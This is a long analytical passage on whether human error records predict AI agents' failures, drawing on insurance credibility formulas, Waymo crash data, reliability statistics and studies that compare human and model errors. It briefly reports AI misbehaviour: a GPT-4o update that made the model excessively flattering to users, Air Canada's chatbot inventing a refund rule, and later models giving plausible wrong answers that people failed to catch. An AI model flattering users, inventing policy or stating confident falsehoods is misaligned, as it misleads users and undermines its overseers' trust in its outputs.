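Those who think a human track record makes AI failures more predictable can reply that current models are more accurate and better calibrated than the ones Schneier and Sanders described in January 2025. Absurd errors, such as claiming that cabbages eat goats, should now be rare. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The reasoning errors that models do make may also be familiar ones. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that the mix of error types in language models resembled that in people.

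The reply is strong against the claim that models blunder anywhere at any time, but weaker against the claim that their errors differ from people's. The same five models averaged only 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Higher accuracy also doesn't make the remaining errors more like people's. If an update removes 40 of an agent's 50 errors, the last 10 could all be ones that no clerk would make. Calibration can also improve and still be poor, as with the confidence scores GPT-5.6-sol and Opus 5 gave on scientific evidence.

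Rapid progress is a problem for this view too. Ray Dillinger, a reader, commented under Schneier and Sanders's essay that models two years later would make different mistakes, partly because researchers try to fix any mistake that attracts attention. A company that replaced its clerks' error categories with a list of typical AI errors from 2025 might find the list out of date as well.

### What the view predicts

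If AI systems fail in their own way, error consistency should be much lower between the agent and a clerk than between two clerks. A large share of the agent's failures should be on requests that clerks almost never got wrong, and auditors should need new categories to describe them. Blurred photos and oddly formatted messages should raise the agent's error rate much more than the clerks'. The agent's worst loss could also exceed any in the clerks' twenty-year record, because nobody had reason to set a limit on a mistake that people didn't make.

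Supervisors who use the clerks' checklist should catch a smaller share of the agent's errors than of the clerks'. A long human record also shouldn't make the agent's failures easier to predict, once researchers account for the agent's greater skill at familiar tasks and the better grading of those tasks.

The substitution argument also implies that some of the desk's errors after the handover should come from the new arrangement itself. For example, a clerk and the agent might each assume that the other has already paid the customer. This prediction could hold even if the agent made exactly the same kinds of mistakes as a clerk.

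## The case for relying on the AI system's own record

Insurance actuaries and reliability researchers mostly use the clerks' record as a standard for the AI agent to meet and as a first guess at how often it will fail, without trying to settle whether it errs the way clerks do. They then replace the guess with results from the agent's own tests and work. The retailer would start from the clerks' 5% error rate and rely on it less as the agent settles more refunds.

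Some insurers think even the agent's own record will go out of date too quickly. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue that insurers should set prices mainly from fresh tests of each system. The report was led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurer that stands to gain from a market in insurance for AI agents. Its co-authors include other insurers, academics, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

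### Weighing a short record against a long one

The earlier estimate of 3.8% for the refund agent gave its own record a weight of 0.4. Actuaries calculate such weights with a formula from 1970:

Z = w / (w + K)

Z is the credibility weight, w is the system's exposure, and K is the exposure at which its own record gets half the weight. If the agent has settled 400 refunds and K is 600, Z is 400 / 1,000 = 0.4. After 5,400 refunds, Z is 0.9. If the agent's error rate is still 2% and the clerks' is 5%, the estimate falls to 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 5% = 2.3%.

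The company has to calculate K by dividing the average random variance within one record, per unit of exposure, by the variance in true failure rates across the reference group. At an error rate of 5%, chance contributes a variance of about 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 per refund. If true error rates have a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points, their variance is 0.009² = 0.000081, and K is roughly 600 refunds. But if the error rates of AI agents typically differ from the clerks' by 5 percentage points, K is only about 18, so after 400 refunds the agent's own record gets a weight of 0.96.

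People who trust the human record and people who think AI fails in its own way therefore disagree partly about K. If K is large, agents' error rates rarely differ much from the clerks', so the human record should count for a long time. Measuring K would require records from many agents that took over from clerks, so a company with one agent has to guess. The formula also deals only with the failure rate, so it can't help a supervisor choose which refunds to check.

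### Waymo's crashes in four cities

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applies credibility weighting to Waymo, which runs robotaxis without human drivers. Jang counted 648 crashes in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026, using reports to the US road-safety regulator, and estimated from Waymo's published mileage that the cars drove about 116 million miles there in that period. The reports include every crash in which the automated system was driving, regardless of fault, so the crash rates are roughly ten times as high as liability claim rates.

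| City | Crashes | Miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Weight on own rate | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

The blended rate combines each city's own rate with the four-city average of 5.59. The weights imply a K of about 56 million miles, so even Phoenix's own record gets less than half the weight. Austin's high rate gets little weight because the cars had driven only about 7 million miles there.

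Jang pulls each city's estimated crash rate toward the average for Waymo's own fleet, not toward the human crash rate. Jang uses the human record to help judge which cities are alike. Seven cities are divided into 5,239 cells, each about 460 metres across and described by its roads, land use, population and past crashes. A small neural network learns to place cells with similar human crash rates close together. Averaging over the cells gives each pair of cities a similarity score of at most 1. Boston scores 0.87 with San Francisco, and Denver scores 0.76 with Austin. The model predicts that Waymo's crash rate in a new city will resemble its rate in similar ones.

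To test the method, Jang fitted several models to three cities at a time and used them to forecast crashes in the fourth. A model that gave every city the same rate did very badly. Models that let the rate vary by city did much better, but using the similarity scores brought no detectable improvement over treating all the cities as equally similar. Four cities are too few to show whether the scores help. In simulations where the learned similarities were correct by design, Jang needed about twelve cities for an 80% chance of detecting their advantage over a simpler measure.

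The forecasts for new cities are very uncertain. For Miami, the median is 0.68 crashes per million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.045 to 11.3. Boston's median is 1.18 (0.14 to 8.3) and Denver's is 0.98 (0.20 to 3.9). All three medians are far below the rates in the four existing cities, apparently because the formula for new cities omits the effect of the software version. In the fitted model, the version involved in about 99% of the crashes increases the crash rate sixfold. Including this effect would raise the medians to roughly 4 for Miami, 7 for Boston and 6 for Denver.

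A little local experience changes these forecasts a lot. If there are no crashes in the first million miles in Miami, the median falls from 0.68 to 0.30, and if there are three, it rises to 2.13. Jang also warns that the similarity scores may miss dangers specific to automated cars, such as those around construction zones and emergency vehicles. The network learned from the street features that go with human crashes, and other features may matter more for a robotaxi.

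### How much failure-free work is enough

Some failures are so rare that a new system may not have had one yet. Suppose auditors check n refunds and find no errors. If the true error rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance is 5%. That requires pn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

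p ≈ 3 / n

By the statistical rule of three, if an agent's 300 audited refunds contain no errors, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 1%. If 3,000 contain none, the bound is 0.1%. An agent with an error rate above the bound would have made at least one error in more than 95% of audits of that size.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same reasoning to road deaths. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, they would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Even cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing this test, because they would cause three deaths on average over that distance.

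Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that it requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Testing for less serious failures takes much less driving. Police reports recorded 190 crashes per 100 million miles, so about 1.6 million crash-free miles would show that automated cars crash no more often than that.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that self-driving cars were safe before companies put them on sale. Waymo's fleet has since covered comparable distances, passing 200 million miles without a driver in February 2026, but it drove most of those miles after Waymo opened the service to the public.

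Reliability researchers try to reduce the mileage needed by also counting evidence from before the road tests. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an assessor who has studied a car's design and is 90% confident that it is 100 times as safe as a human driver. The method assigns the other 10% to the worst case, which here is that the car is no safer than a human driver. The odds in the car's favour therefore start at 9 to 1. The chance of driving 69 million miles without a death is 99% for the very safe car and 47% for the human-level car. Driving that far without a death therefore multiplies the odds by 0.99 / 0.47, or about 2.1, and brings them to 19 to 1, which is 95% confidence. An assessor who began with only 10% confidence would need 476 million miles to reach 95%.

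For very rare failures, the first guess can therefore matter more than years of driving. In this example, that guess comes from checks on the car's design, such as engineers separately verifying a simple backup system, and the human record is used only to set the standard the car must meet.

The AI system's own record can also lack detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can fail by braking when it shouldn't or by not braking when it should. If the log counts failures without recording their type, an assessor who is trying to be cautious can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. When the monitor brakes and no crash follows, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking to classify the event. A refund company has the same problem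 when a supervisor blocks a payment and nobody checks whether the agent was right.

### When an update changes the system

A team of clerks changes slowly as people join and leave, but a company can replace the model behind its agent overnight. Jang describes each new release of driving software as a sudden change in the risk being insured. The old version's record is still some evidence about the new one, but its weight depends on how sure the company is that the update did no harm.

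Zhao and colleagues calculate how many miles a new version of a self-driving car must drive without a death when the old version already has a good record. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which in their example is just enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death. If the assessor is 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, far more than the old version needed.

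The last figure looks absurd, but there is a reason for it. The method assumes the worst case that fits the assessor's beliefs, which here includes a 20% chance that the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is only as safe as a human driver. Clean miles by the old version can't rule that out. The assessor also starts with no separate confidence in the new version's design. If engineers checked the new design as carefully as the old one, the company could make a stronger case. (*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) makes a similar assumption about a car that stays the same while the season changes.)

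Updates are a bigger problem for AI agents than for cars because agents change faster. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task a coding agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. A customer's risk can therefore change a lot before an annual insurance policy comes up for renewal. Suppose the retailer audits 1,000 refunds a month and gets a new model every month. Even if the auditors never find an error, the current version's record can't bring the upper bound on the error rate below 0.3%. To get below that, the company has to assume something about how the versions are related.

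Updates to the agent weaken the case against the human record because they can make last month's statistics about the agent out of date. If the clerks' errors came mostly from a badly written policy, that finding remains true after every update. But a stable record is useful only if it describes what we need to predict, and twenty years of data on clerks can't show whether Tuesday's update made the agent misread dates.

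### When every copy fails together

The rule of three assumes that failures are independent. A thousand refunds by different clerks are fairly close to a thousand separate trials, but the same number by copies of one model may be closer to a single trial if the danger is a fault that all the copies share. Counting more refunds doesn't help much with that kind of failure. The company would have to count updates or years instead, and it has very few of either.

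Trout and colleagues estimate that three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) supply the models behind more than 80% of business use. A fault in one model could therefore cause losses for thousands of insured companies at once. In 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering to its users, and the company reversed it a week later. The risk is limited because suppliers offer several families of models that fail in different ways, and because most developers keep a backup from another supplier.

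Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, show why insurers can't remove this risk by insuring more customers. Suppose 1,000 retailers use agents built on the same model. In an ordinary year each loses $10,000 on average, but with probability q = 1% a fault in the model costs every one of them $500,000. The expected loss per retailer is 0.99 × $10,000 + 0.01 × $500,000 = $14,900. As the number of retailers grows, the variance of their average loss approaches

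q(1 − q) × (bad-year loss − ordinary loss)²

which here is 0.0099 × ($490,000)². The standard deviation is its square root, about $49,000 per retailer. If the same 1% disaster struck each retailer independently, the standard deviation of the average would be only about $1,500.

An insurer that charged each retailer $20,000 a year would collect $20 million and pay out about $10 million in most years, but in a bad year it would owe $500 million. There is a 90% chance that ten years of past data would include no bad year. The average annual loss per retailer would then be about $10,000, and the insurer could easily mistake the business for a very safe one.

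Average results can improve while the worst losses grow. Trout and colleagues estimate that AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, though they consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. They also think the largest losses are rising. Their examples range from a refund rule that Air Canada's chatbot invented to a lawsuit over AI search results that allegedly cost a solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

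For now, insurers mostly avoid the risk of shared failures. They exclude losses that originate in the supplier's model and cap cover in the tens of millions of dollars. The retailer bears any losses that are excluded or exceed the cap.

The human record is even less useful for predicting a bad year in which many AI agents make the same mistake at once. Clerks at 1,000 retailers don't all start making the same mistake on the same morning, so data about them can't show how often 1,000 agents will.

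### Using tests in place of claims

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but Xu and colleagues note that no set of settled claims for AI agents exists yet. Trout and colleagues reply that insurers can use performance tests as "quasi-actuarial data". An evaluator gives the agent realistic work and counts its failures, so insurers get something like a claims table without waiting for real losses. The tests cover the version of the system that the insured company now uses, including its instructions and safeguards.

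They would still rely partly on the human record to estimate the cost of each failure. They point out that a company faces much the same legal risk whether a chatbot or an employee reproduces copyrighted text, causes a data breach or gives bad financial advice. Suppose the refund agent overpays in 12 of 1,000 simulated requests, and the clerks' records show that an overpayment costs $90 on average. With 50,000 refunds a year, the expected annual loss is 0.012 × $90 × 50,000 = $54,000. The insurer would then adjust for the system's safeguards, the industry and the risk of shared failures. It would also hire testers to attack the agent and find out how bad a single failure could get, for example by trying to make it send a very large payment.

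The clerks' error costs apply to the agent only if its errors are of similar size. A clerk who types an extra zero will usually notice that $1,900 is a strange price for headphones. If an agent doesn't notice, the clerks' average overpayment of $90 is too low an estimate for the agent, and only attacks on the agent itself and audits of it would reveal this.

Trout and colleagues use nuclear power as their main precedent for pricing the risk of a technology with almost no history. Early nuclear insurers estimated that a serious accident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, and a later study found that this was about the right order of magnitude. A government report from the same period put the figure at once in 20,000 reactor-years. This shows that engineers who inspect a technology closely can sometimes make good forecasts without much data. But it is one success, and reactors change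 slowly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the cycle of development, use and learning takes about 50 years for nuclear plants and 8 months for AI agents.

Tests also have the same statistical limits as real work. An agent that passes 3,000 simulated refunds could still fail on one in 1,000, and the simulation may leave out the requests that cause trouble in December. Faulty answer keys, like those in the airline benchmark, distort the results further. Most importantly, nobody has yet shown how well test scores predict insurance losses. Trout and colleagues expect early audits to reveal which tests are the most predictive, so their proposal is reasonable but not yet proven.

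Xu and colleagues would look more closely at what the agent does on each job. Their method scores every action on features such as whether the agent can undo it and how much damage it could cause, then combines the score with what the customer has at stake. For simulated customers, this reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. But the researchers wrote the rules that generated the losses, so the improvement on real claims could be much smaller. On 5,000 records of real coding agents, the score's discrimination was 0.64, only somewhat better than chance (0.5).

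They conclude that insurers can price an agent only in a defined role, with limited permissions and comparable past jobs. That could include a refund agent but would rule out a general-purpose assistant with access to everything. A long human track record may help indirectly, because over twenty years the retailer has probably settled what counts as a refund, who may approve one and what a wrong one costs. Those definitions make it easier to build a useful record for the agent, even if the clerks' own error rate is irrelevant.

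### How to test this view

If the agent's own record is the best guide, its errors last month should predict its errors next month better than the clerks' record does. Once a few thousand of the agent's refunds have been audited, adding the clerks' error rate should hardly improve the forecast. Forecasts should get worse after a major update and recover as the new version handles more refunds. A list of the agent's past errors should also be more useful than the clerks' error categories for predicting which cases the agent will get wrong and how.

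This case differs most from the case for the human record on novel tasks, which lack a long human record. If the system's own record is the better guide, an agent that has settled 100,000 disputes with customers' AI shopping agents should be about as predictable as one that has settled 100,000 refunds, provided the two jobs are equally varied and auditors can grade both equally well. This will be hard to test for some time, because companies have mostly given agents work that people did first.

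## Whether people and AI systems fail on the same cases

Some people think the clerks' record helps predict the refund agent's failures, so they expect the agent to fail on many of the same requests. Others think AI fails differently from people and don't expect this overlap. People who trust only the agent's own record can wait for its errors to accumulate, but a supervisor has to decide on the first day which refunds to check.

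Researchers have mostly studied this with exam questions and puzzles, because hundreds of people and dozens of models can answer the same ones. They usually report a correlation rather than error consistency. A correlation near 1 means people and models find the same questions hard, 0 means the two are unrelated, and near −1 means the questions people find hardest are the easiest for models. Answering one question is much simpler than a task that takes an agent many steps, so these results are only a rough guide to agents.

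### Questions that people find hard

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4. The models added numbers, solved anagrams, answered questions about cities and science, and edited text such as timetables. The researchers gave each question a difficulty score from 0 to 100, which estimates how often people would expect an average person to fail. A three-letter anagram scored 18 and a 16-letter one 97.

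On nearly every test, models gave fewer correct answers as the difficulty people expected rose, so human expectations helped to predict which questions models would get wrong. But models were rarely reliable on even the easiest questions. No model in Meta's LLaMA family got 60% of them right, after adjusting the science results for lucky guesses. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, and it was almost perfect only on easy science questions. Zhou and colleagues describe models that can add numbers of 50 digits or more but fail when asked to "Add 3913 and 92", though they may answer correctly if the prompt is "3913 + 92 =".

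The researchers also asked people to judge whether the models' answers were correct. In every range of difficulty, the models made some errors and people could not be relied on to spot them. People often overlooked errors on hard questions. Early models often avoided a question, while later ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer. All these models are now old. The difficulty scores also mostly reflect how hard people expected the questions to be, so a record of people's actual errors might have predicted the models' failures better.

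Lei, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *GAOKAO-Eval*, found a weaker link to human difficulty. They gave models new questions from China's university entrance exam, and 54 teachers helped to grade the answers. The models had all come out before the exam, so they couldn't have seen the questions in training. The researchers compared the scores with the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing:

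probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The chance rises to 73% if the question is one unit easier and falls to 27% if it is one unit harder. The language models' scores barely followed this curve, changing little with difficulty and varying widely between questions of similar difficulty. Predicting the average score for every question would have been more accurate than using the curve. However, the difficulty ratings combined human judgments with those of AI models, and the teachers graded some of the models' answers inconsistently. Both problems could hide a real relationship between difficulty and the models' scores.

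A better test uses difficulty measured on real students. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses such measurements for 4,183 questions from four exams. More than 300 medical students had answered each of the medical questions. The researchers treated 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, as another group of students and used the Rasch model to estimate how hard each question was for the models.

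| Exam | Questions | Correlation between student and model difficulty | Hardest third for students: share that about 90% of models solved | Easiest third for students: share that most models failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.39 | 32.2% | 1.3% |

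A supervisor mainly needs to know whether the agent's failures fall on cases that people also find hard. Nearly all the models in the medical results solved most of the questions that students found hardest, but this is weaker evidence against overlap than it looks, because a model can solve most hard cases and still have most of its failures among them. Suppose clerks find 200 of 1,000 refunds hard, and the agent fails on 10 of those and on 2 of the other 800. It gets 95% of the hard refunds right, and the correlation between a refund being hard for clerks and the agent failing on it is only 0.17. Yet a supervisor who checks the 200 hard refunds will catch 10 of the 12 failures.

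The last column of the table suggests that something similar could be true of the exams, since questions that students found easy were almost never failed by a majority of the models. It doesn't show that any one model is reliable on easy questions, because up to ten of the 21 models could fail one without it counting in that column.

A company without a long human record may not be able to rely on a model to predict which cases people would find hard. Li and colleagues also showed models each question with its correct answer and had them estimate how hard students would find it. The estimates had an average correlation of only 0.28 with the questions' actual difficulty for students. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, and the newer GPT-5 reached 0.34. The models' estimates also predicted their own errors poorly, with an average discrimination of 0.56, only slightly better than chance. Telling the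 models to answer like weak students typically changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### Types of task that people find easy

*Humanity's First Exam* reports a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 categories of question, which means that models tended to do worse in the categories where people did better. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among people's best categories, but models did badly on them. With a pattern like this in failure rates, a company that used its clerks' error rates to decide which types of work to check would choose the wrong types.

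The test contains only questions that some model had already failed, so the size of the correlation is weak evidence about ordinary work. The researchers also tested people on all 315 candidate questions but tested most of the models only on the 136 that passed later checks. That difference probably doesn't explain the reversal, because the same broad categories were hard for the five models used to write the questions, which were tested on all 315.

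Human results also didn't help predict which individual questions models would miss. On average, models got 89% of attempts right on questions that all four human testers had solved, and 93% on those that one tester had missed. But four testers are too few to separate easy questions from slightly harder ones very well. If 90% of people can answer a question, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one of four testers will miss it.

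Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, found no relationship between how hard tasks were for people and how hard they were for models in grading schoolchildren's short written answers, which people have done for much longer. Hardy combined 890 results from studies of language models on ten grading tasks, and used agreement between human graders to measure how hard each task was for people. This agreement did not predict how closely the models' grades would match human ones (estimated effect 0.00, 95% interval −0.27 to 0.28). Some of the tasks that human graders found easiest were the hardest for models.

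The children's task was a better guide to how closely models would match human grades. Models matched them less closely on answers that depended on interpreting a text than on answers about science. A supervisor could use a difference like this to predict the failure rate on each type of answer, even if human graders find both types equally easy.

Hardy's result covers only ten grading tasks, so it can't rule out a moderate relationship in either direction. Graders may also disagree because the marking instructions are vague, rather than because any of them made an error. Still, some relationship would be expected even if models and people had nothing in common, because a model can't match human grades very closely when those grades are inconsistent.

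### Mistakes that people and models share

Other researchers have found much more overlap. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gave 160 short puzzles to 120 people and eight models. Each puzzle gives the beginning and end of a story and asks which of two explanations fits better. One story begins with Alec working at a Renaissance fair and ends with the performers having to pretend that something was part of the act. The correct explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance, and the wrong one is that Alec jumped up in front of everyone.

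About 30 people answered each puzzle. After an adjustment for length, the correlation between the shares of people and models that solved a puzzle was 0.668. People averaged 84.6% on puzzles that at least six of the eight models solved, but 48.7% on puzzles that at least six models failed, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The models also wrote longer reasoning on puzzles that took people longer, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.55.

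This is direct evidence about predicting which cases AI systems will fail, but wrong answer keys could account for part of the overlap. If a key names the worse explanation, people and models who choose the better one will both be marked wrong. Suppose people and models each average 85% on the puzzles with correct keys, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across puzzles and no relationship between their errors. If ten of the 160 keys are reversed, so that both groups average 15% on those puzzles, the reversed keys alone will produce a correlation of about 0.56. Nobody has shown that ten keys are wrong. If wrong keys explained all the puzzles that most models failed, people should have scored far below their actual 48.7% on those puzzles, so at least some of the overlap is probably real.

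*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* found overlap between human and AI failures on questions about everyday events. In one question, coffee is on a table, someone turns on the stove, and people must say whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. It gets colder, because it isn't on the stove, and 79% of people got this right. When the researchers changed the coffee to stew, fewer than 1% did. Presumably people associate stew with stoves so strongly that they overlook the table. Such changes also affected models' results. Across a set of these variations, the correlation between human results and those of one model, Gemma 4 12B, was 0.40.

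The main test used 433 questions, 142 people and 46 models. The researchers grouped the questions into 22 combinations of topic and format. Across these groups, the correlation between human accuracy and Gemma's preference for the right answer was 0.89. Of all the models, Gemma's results fitted the human ones best, so this is the most favourable figure. People in a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same questions again, so they weren't just guessing.

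The result fits the idea that models learn shared misunderstandings from human text, but it applies less to stronger current systems. People averaged 71% and Gemma only 61%. DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%) resembled people less because they avoided mistakes that people often made.

### Similar mistakes on different puzzles

People and models can also make the same kind of mistake without making it on the same cases. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* compared their errors on visual puzzles from the ARC collection. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a coloured grid before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour every shape blue except the least common one, which becomes red. The most frequent wrong answer made the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples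 but not the third.

To describe such mistakes precisely, the researchers started with a short computer program that applies the correct rule. They then used a language model to generate changes of a few lines that might produce a particular wrong answer. They ran each altered program and kept it only if it reproduced that answer exactly. They found a matching program for about half of the human errors and for 51% to 63% of the errors by two models, one of which they tested at three levels of reasoning effort.

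The most common error for both people and models was to do the right operation but base it on the wrong feature, as with the rightmost shape. This accounted for 45% of the human errors that the programs could reproduce and for 43% to 64% of the models'. A smaller difference was that people more often skipped a drawing or colouring step, while models more often added unnecessary arithmetic.

The researchers then trained classifiers to tell from a program whether a person or a model had made the error. They tested the classifiers on 56 puzzles that people and every version of the models had sometimes got wrong. Discrimination was between 0.65 and 0.69, so the classifiers did better than chance but were often wrong. They recognised errors more easily when the models were less accurate than people (0.68 to 0.77). For models that were more accurate than people, discrimination was between 0.57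 and 0.63, which was not reliably better than chance.

A human record could therefore be quite useful for predicting what kinds of errors a model makes on these puzzles, but it was much less useful for predicting which puzzles the model fails. Across 400 puzzles, the correlation between human and model success rates was only 0.30 to 0.34. The comparison of error kinds also leaves out the half of errors that no slightly altered program could reproduce, and people and models may differ most on those.

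For a refund desk, this would mean that the agent might make the same kinds of errors as the clerks, even if it made them on different requests. A supervisor could keep a check for payments based on the wrong date, for example, but would have to run it on all refunds, not just those that clerks used to get wrong.

### Models' errors resemble each other more

If the agent has no record of its own yet, another AI system's record may be a better substitute than the clerks'. On the ARC puzzles, the correlations between versions of the models were 0.49 to 0.82, well above the 0.30 to 0.34 between models and people. This is partly because three of the four versions were the same model with different amounts of reasoning. But Li and colleagues also found that 21 models' estimates of difficulty agreed more with each other than with the students' results.

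*Humanity's First Exam* offers more evidence from recent models. Its questions come in families of four close variants. In families where at least three models failed at least one variant, the variant with the most failures accounted for 61% of the failed attempts on average. If each model's failures had fallen on a random variant, the figure would have been 43%. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of 18 models failed the same variant but had little trouble with the other three.

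The company could use this pattern when it chooses the reference group for its credibility weighting. If the pattern holds for refunds, records from other retailers' AI agents should be a better guide to which refunds to check than the record of its own clerks. The company would also have a reason not to rely on a second model to catch the first one's errors.

Another result from the same test weakens the case for relying on the AI system's own record. A model that failed one variant was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the others. In most families where one of the 12 best models failed at all, it failed only one variant and got the other three right every time. So if the agent misreads one photo of a scratched case, its log may not show which similar photo it will misread next.

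### Why the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions. Suppose the agent fails on 8 of 800 easy refunds and 40 of 200 hard ones, which makes it 20 times as likely to fail on a hard refund. If a researcher builds a test from eight easy refunds and eight hard ones, all of which the agent failed, the two groups will look equally difficult for the agent because the selection has removed the difference. *Humanity's First Exam* also selected questions by failure, but less strictly, since it required only one failure by one model.

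Arthur's puzzles may have had the opposite bias. Their creators had people make small changes that turned a good explanation into a wrong one, then used an older language model to select pairs that were hard to tell apart. This tends to leave puzzles in which the difference is hard for both people and models to see. Some of the everyday questions in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* had a tempting wrong association, such as stew and a stove, which a model trained on human text has probably learned too. Li and colleagues used ordinary exam questions, not ones selected to trip up models, so their moderate correlations are a better guide to routine work.

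Group averages can also make overlap look stronger than it is for single cases. Suppose clerks and the agent each fail on 10% of gift returns and 1% of other refunds, but their errors within each group are independent. Their error rates match perfectly across the two groups, yet the agent is no more likely to fail on a gift return that a clerk got wrong than on any other gift return. The correlation of 0.89 for everyday reasoning was calculated across groups, and the match on single questions was only moderate. Group results are still useful for deciding which types of refund to check, as long as the supervisor can tell which group a refund belongs to.

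Accuracy matters because a model that solves almost everything leaves few failures to compare. On the medical exam, about 90% of the models solved 75.6% of the questions. Those questions can range from easy to very hard for students but look almost equally easy for models, which lowers the correlation. Error consistency has the same weakness, so a low score for a very accurate model is weak evidence that its failures are unlike people's.

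The size of the human sample also matters, because chance affects a question's apparent difficulty much more when four people have answered it than when 300 have. Twenty years of refund decisions should be better than either, provided the clerks saw many requests of each type. If they saw each type only a few times, the record would be nearly as noisy as a small experiment.

Finally, the studies used models of different ages and abilities. Zhou and colleagues come closest to tracking how overlap with human failures changes across generations, because they compared successive models in three families. Between 2020 and 2023, larger models and further training raised accuracy but did not produce a range of easy questions that the models answered reliably. Models trained to follow instructions also matched human difficulty less closely than the basic versions did. The stronger models in *Reasoning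 as Pattern Matching* also resembled people less.

On ARC, however, model accuracy ranged from 25% to 81%, yet every version had about the same weak correlation with people. The more accurate versions also made errors that were harder to distinguish from human ones. If this holds more widely, better models will still fail on somewhat different cases from people, but their mistakes will look more familiar to supervisors.

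## What human records predict about software agents

Unlike answering an exam question, repairing a retailer's refund software may take an AI agent hundreds of steps. Researchers can compare agents with people on this kind of work because they have timed skilled professionals doing the same jobs. These times measure how much effort the jobs took, but not what errors people made. Researchers have mostly used them to study whether an agent is more likely to fail at a job that takes people longer.

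### Rating tasks by human time

The best-known method comes from METR, a non-profit research group that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) began with 170 tasks, most of them in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes a person about 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and getting a 30-fold speedup from a program that tests financial trades takes 8 hours. The longest task takes 30 hours.

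Next, the researchers hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them on the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the task counts as 2 hours long. They estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human timings. They then ran each agent about eight times on every task and marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

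Finally, they fitted a curve to each agent's results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The formula resembles the Rasch model for exam questions, with the logarithm of human time in place of a question's difficulty. If β is 1, the formula simplifies to h / (h + t). An agent with a 4-hour horizon would then succeed on 4/5 (80%) of 1-hour tasks and 4/12 (33%) of 8-hour tasks.

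The time humans took on a task explained about 80% of the variation between tasks in the models' average success rate. This relationship is much stronger than most of the correlations for exams and puzzles, but the tasks also range from one second to 30 hours, and any sensible measure of difficulty would separate picking out a shell script from a day of specialist programming.

Over a narrower range, human time can be nearly useless for predicting AI failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on a larger set of 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and got better predictions on held-out tasks. Difficulty for AI rose steadily with human time over most of the range but hardly changed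 between 2 and 30 minutes. If most of the repairs in a company's log took its programmers 5 to 25 minutes, those times would be little help in predicting which repairs an agent will fail.

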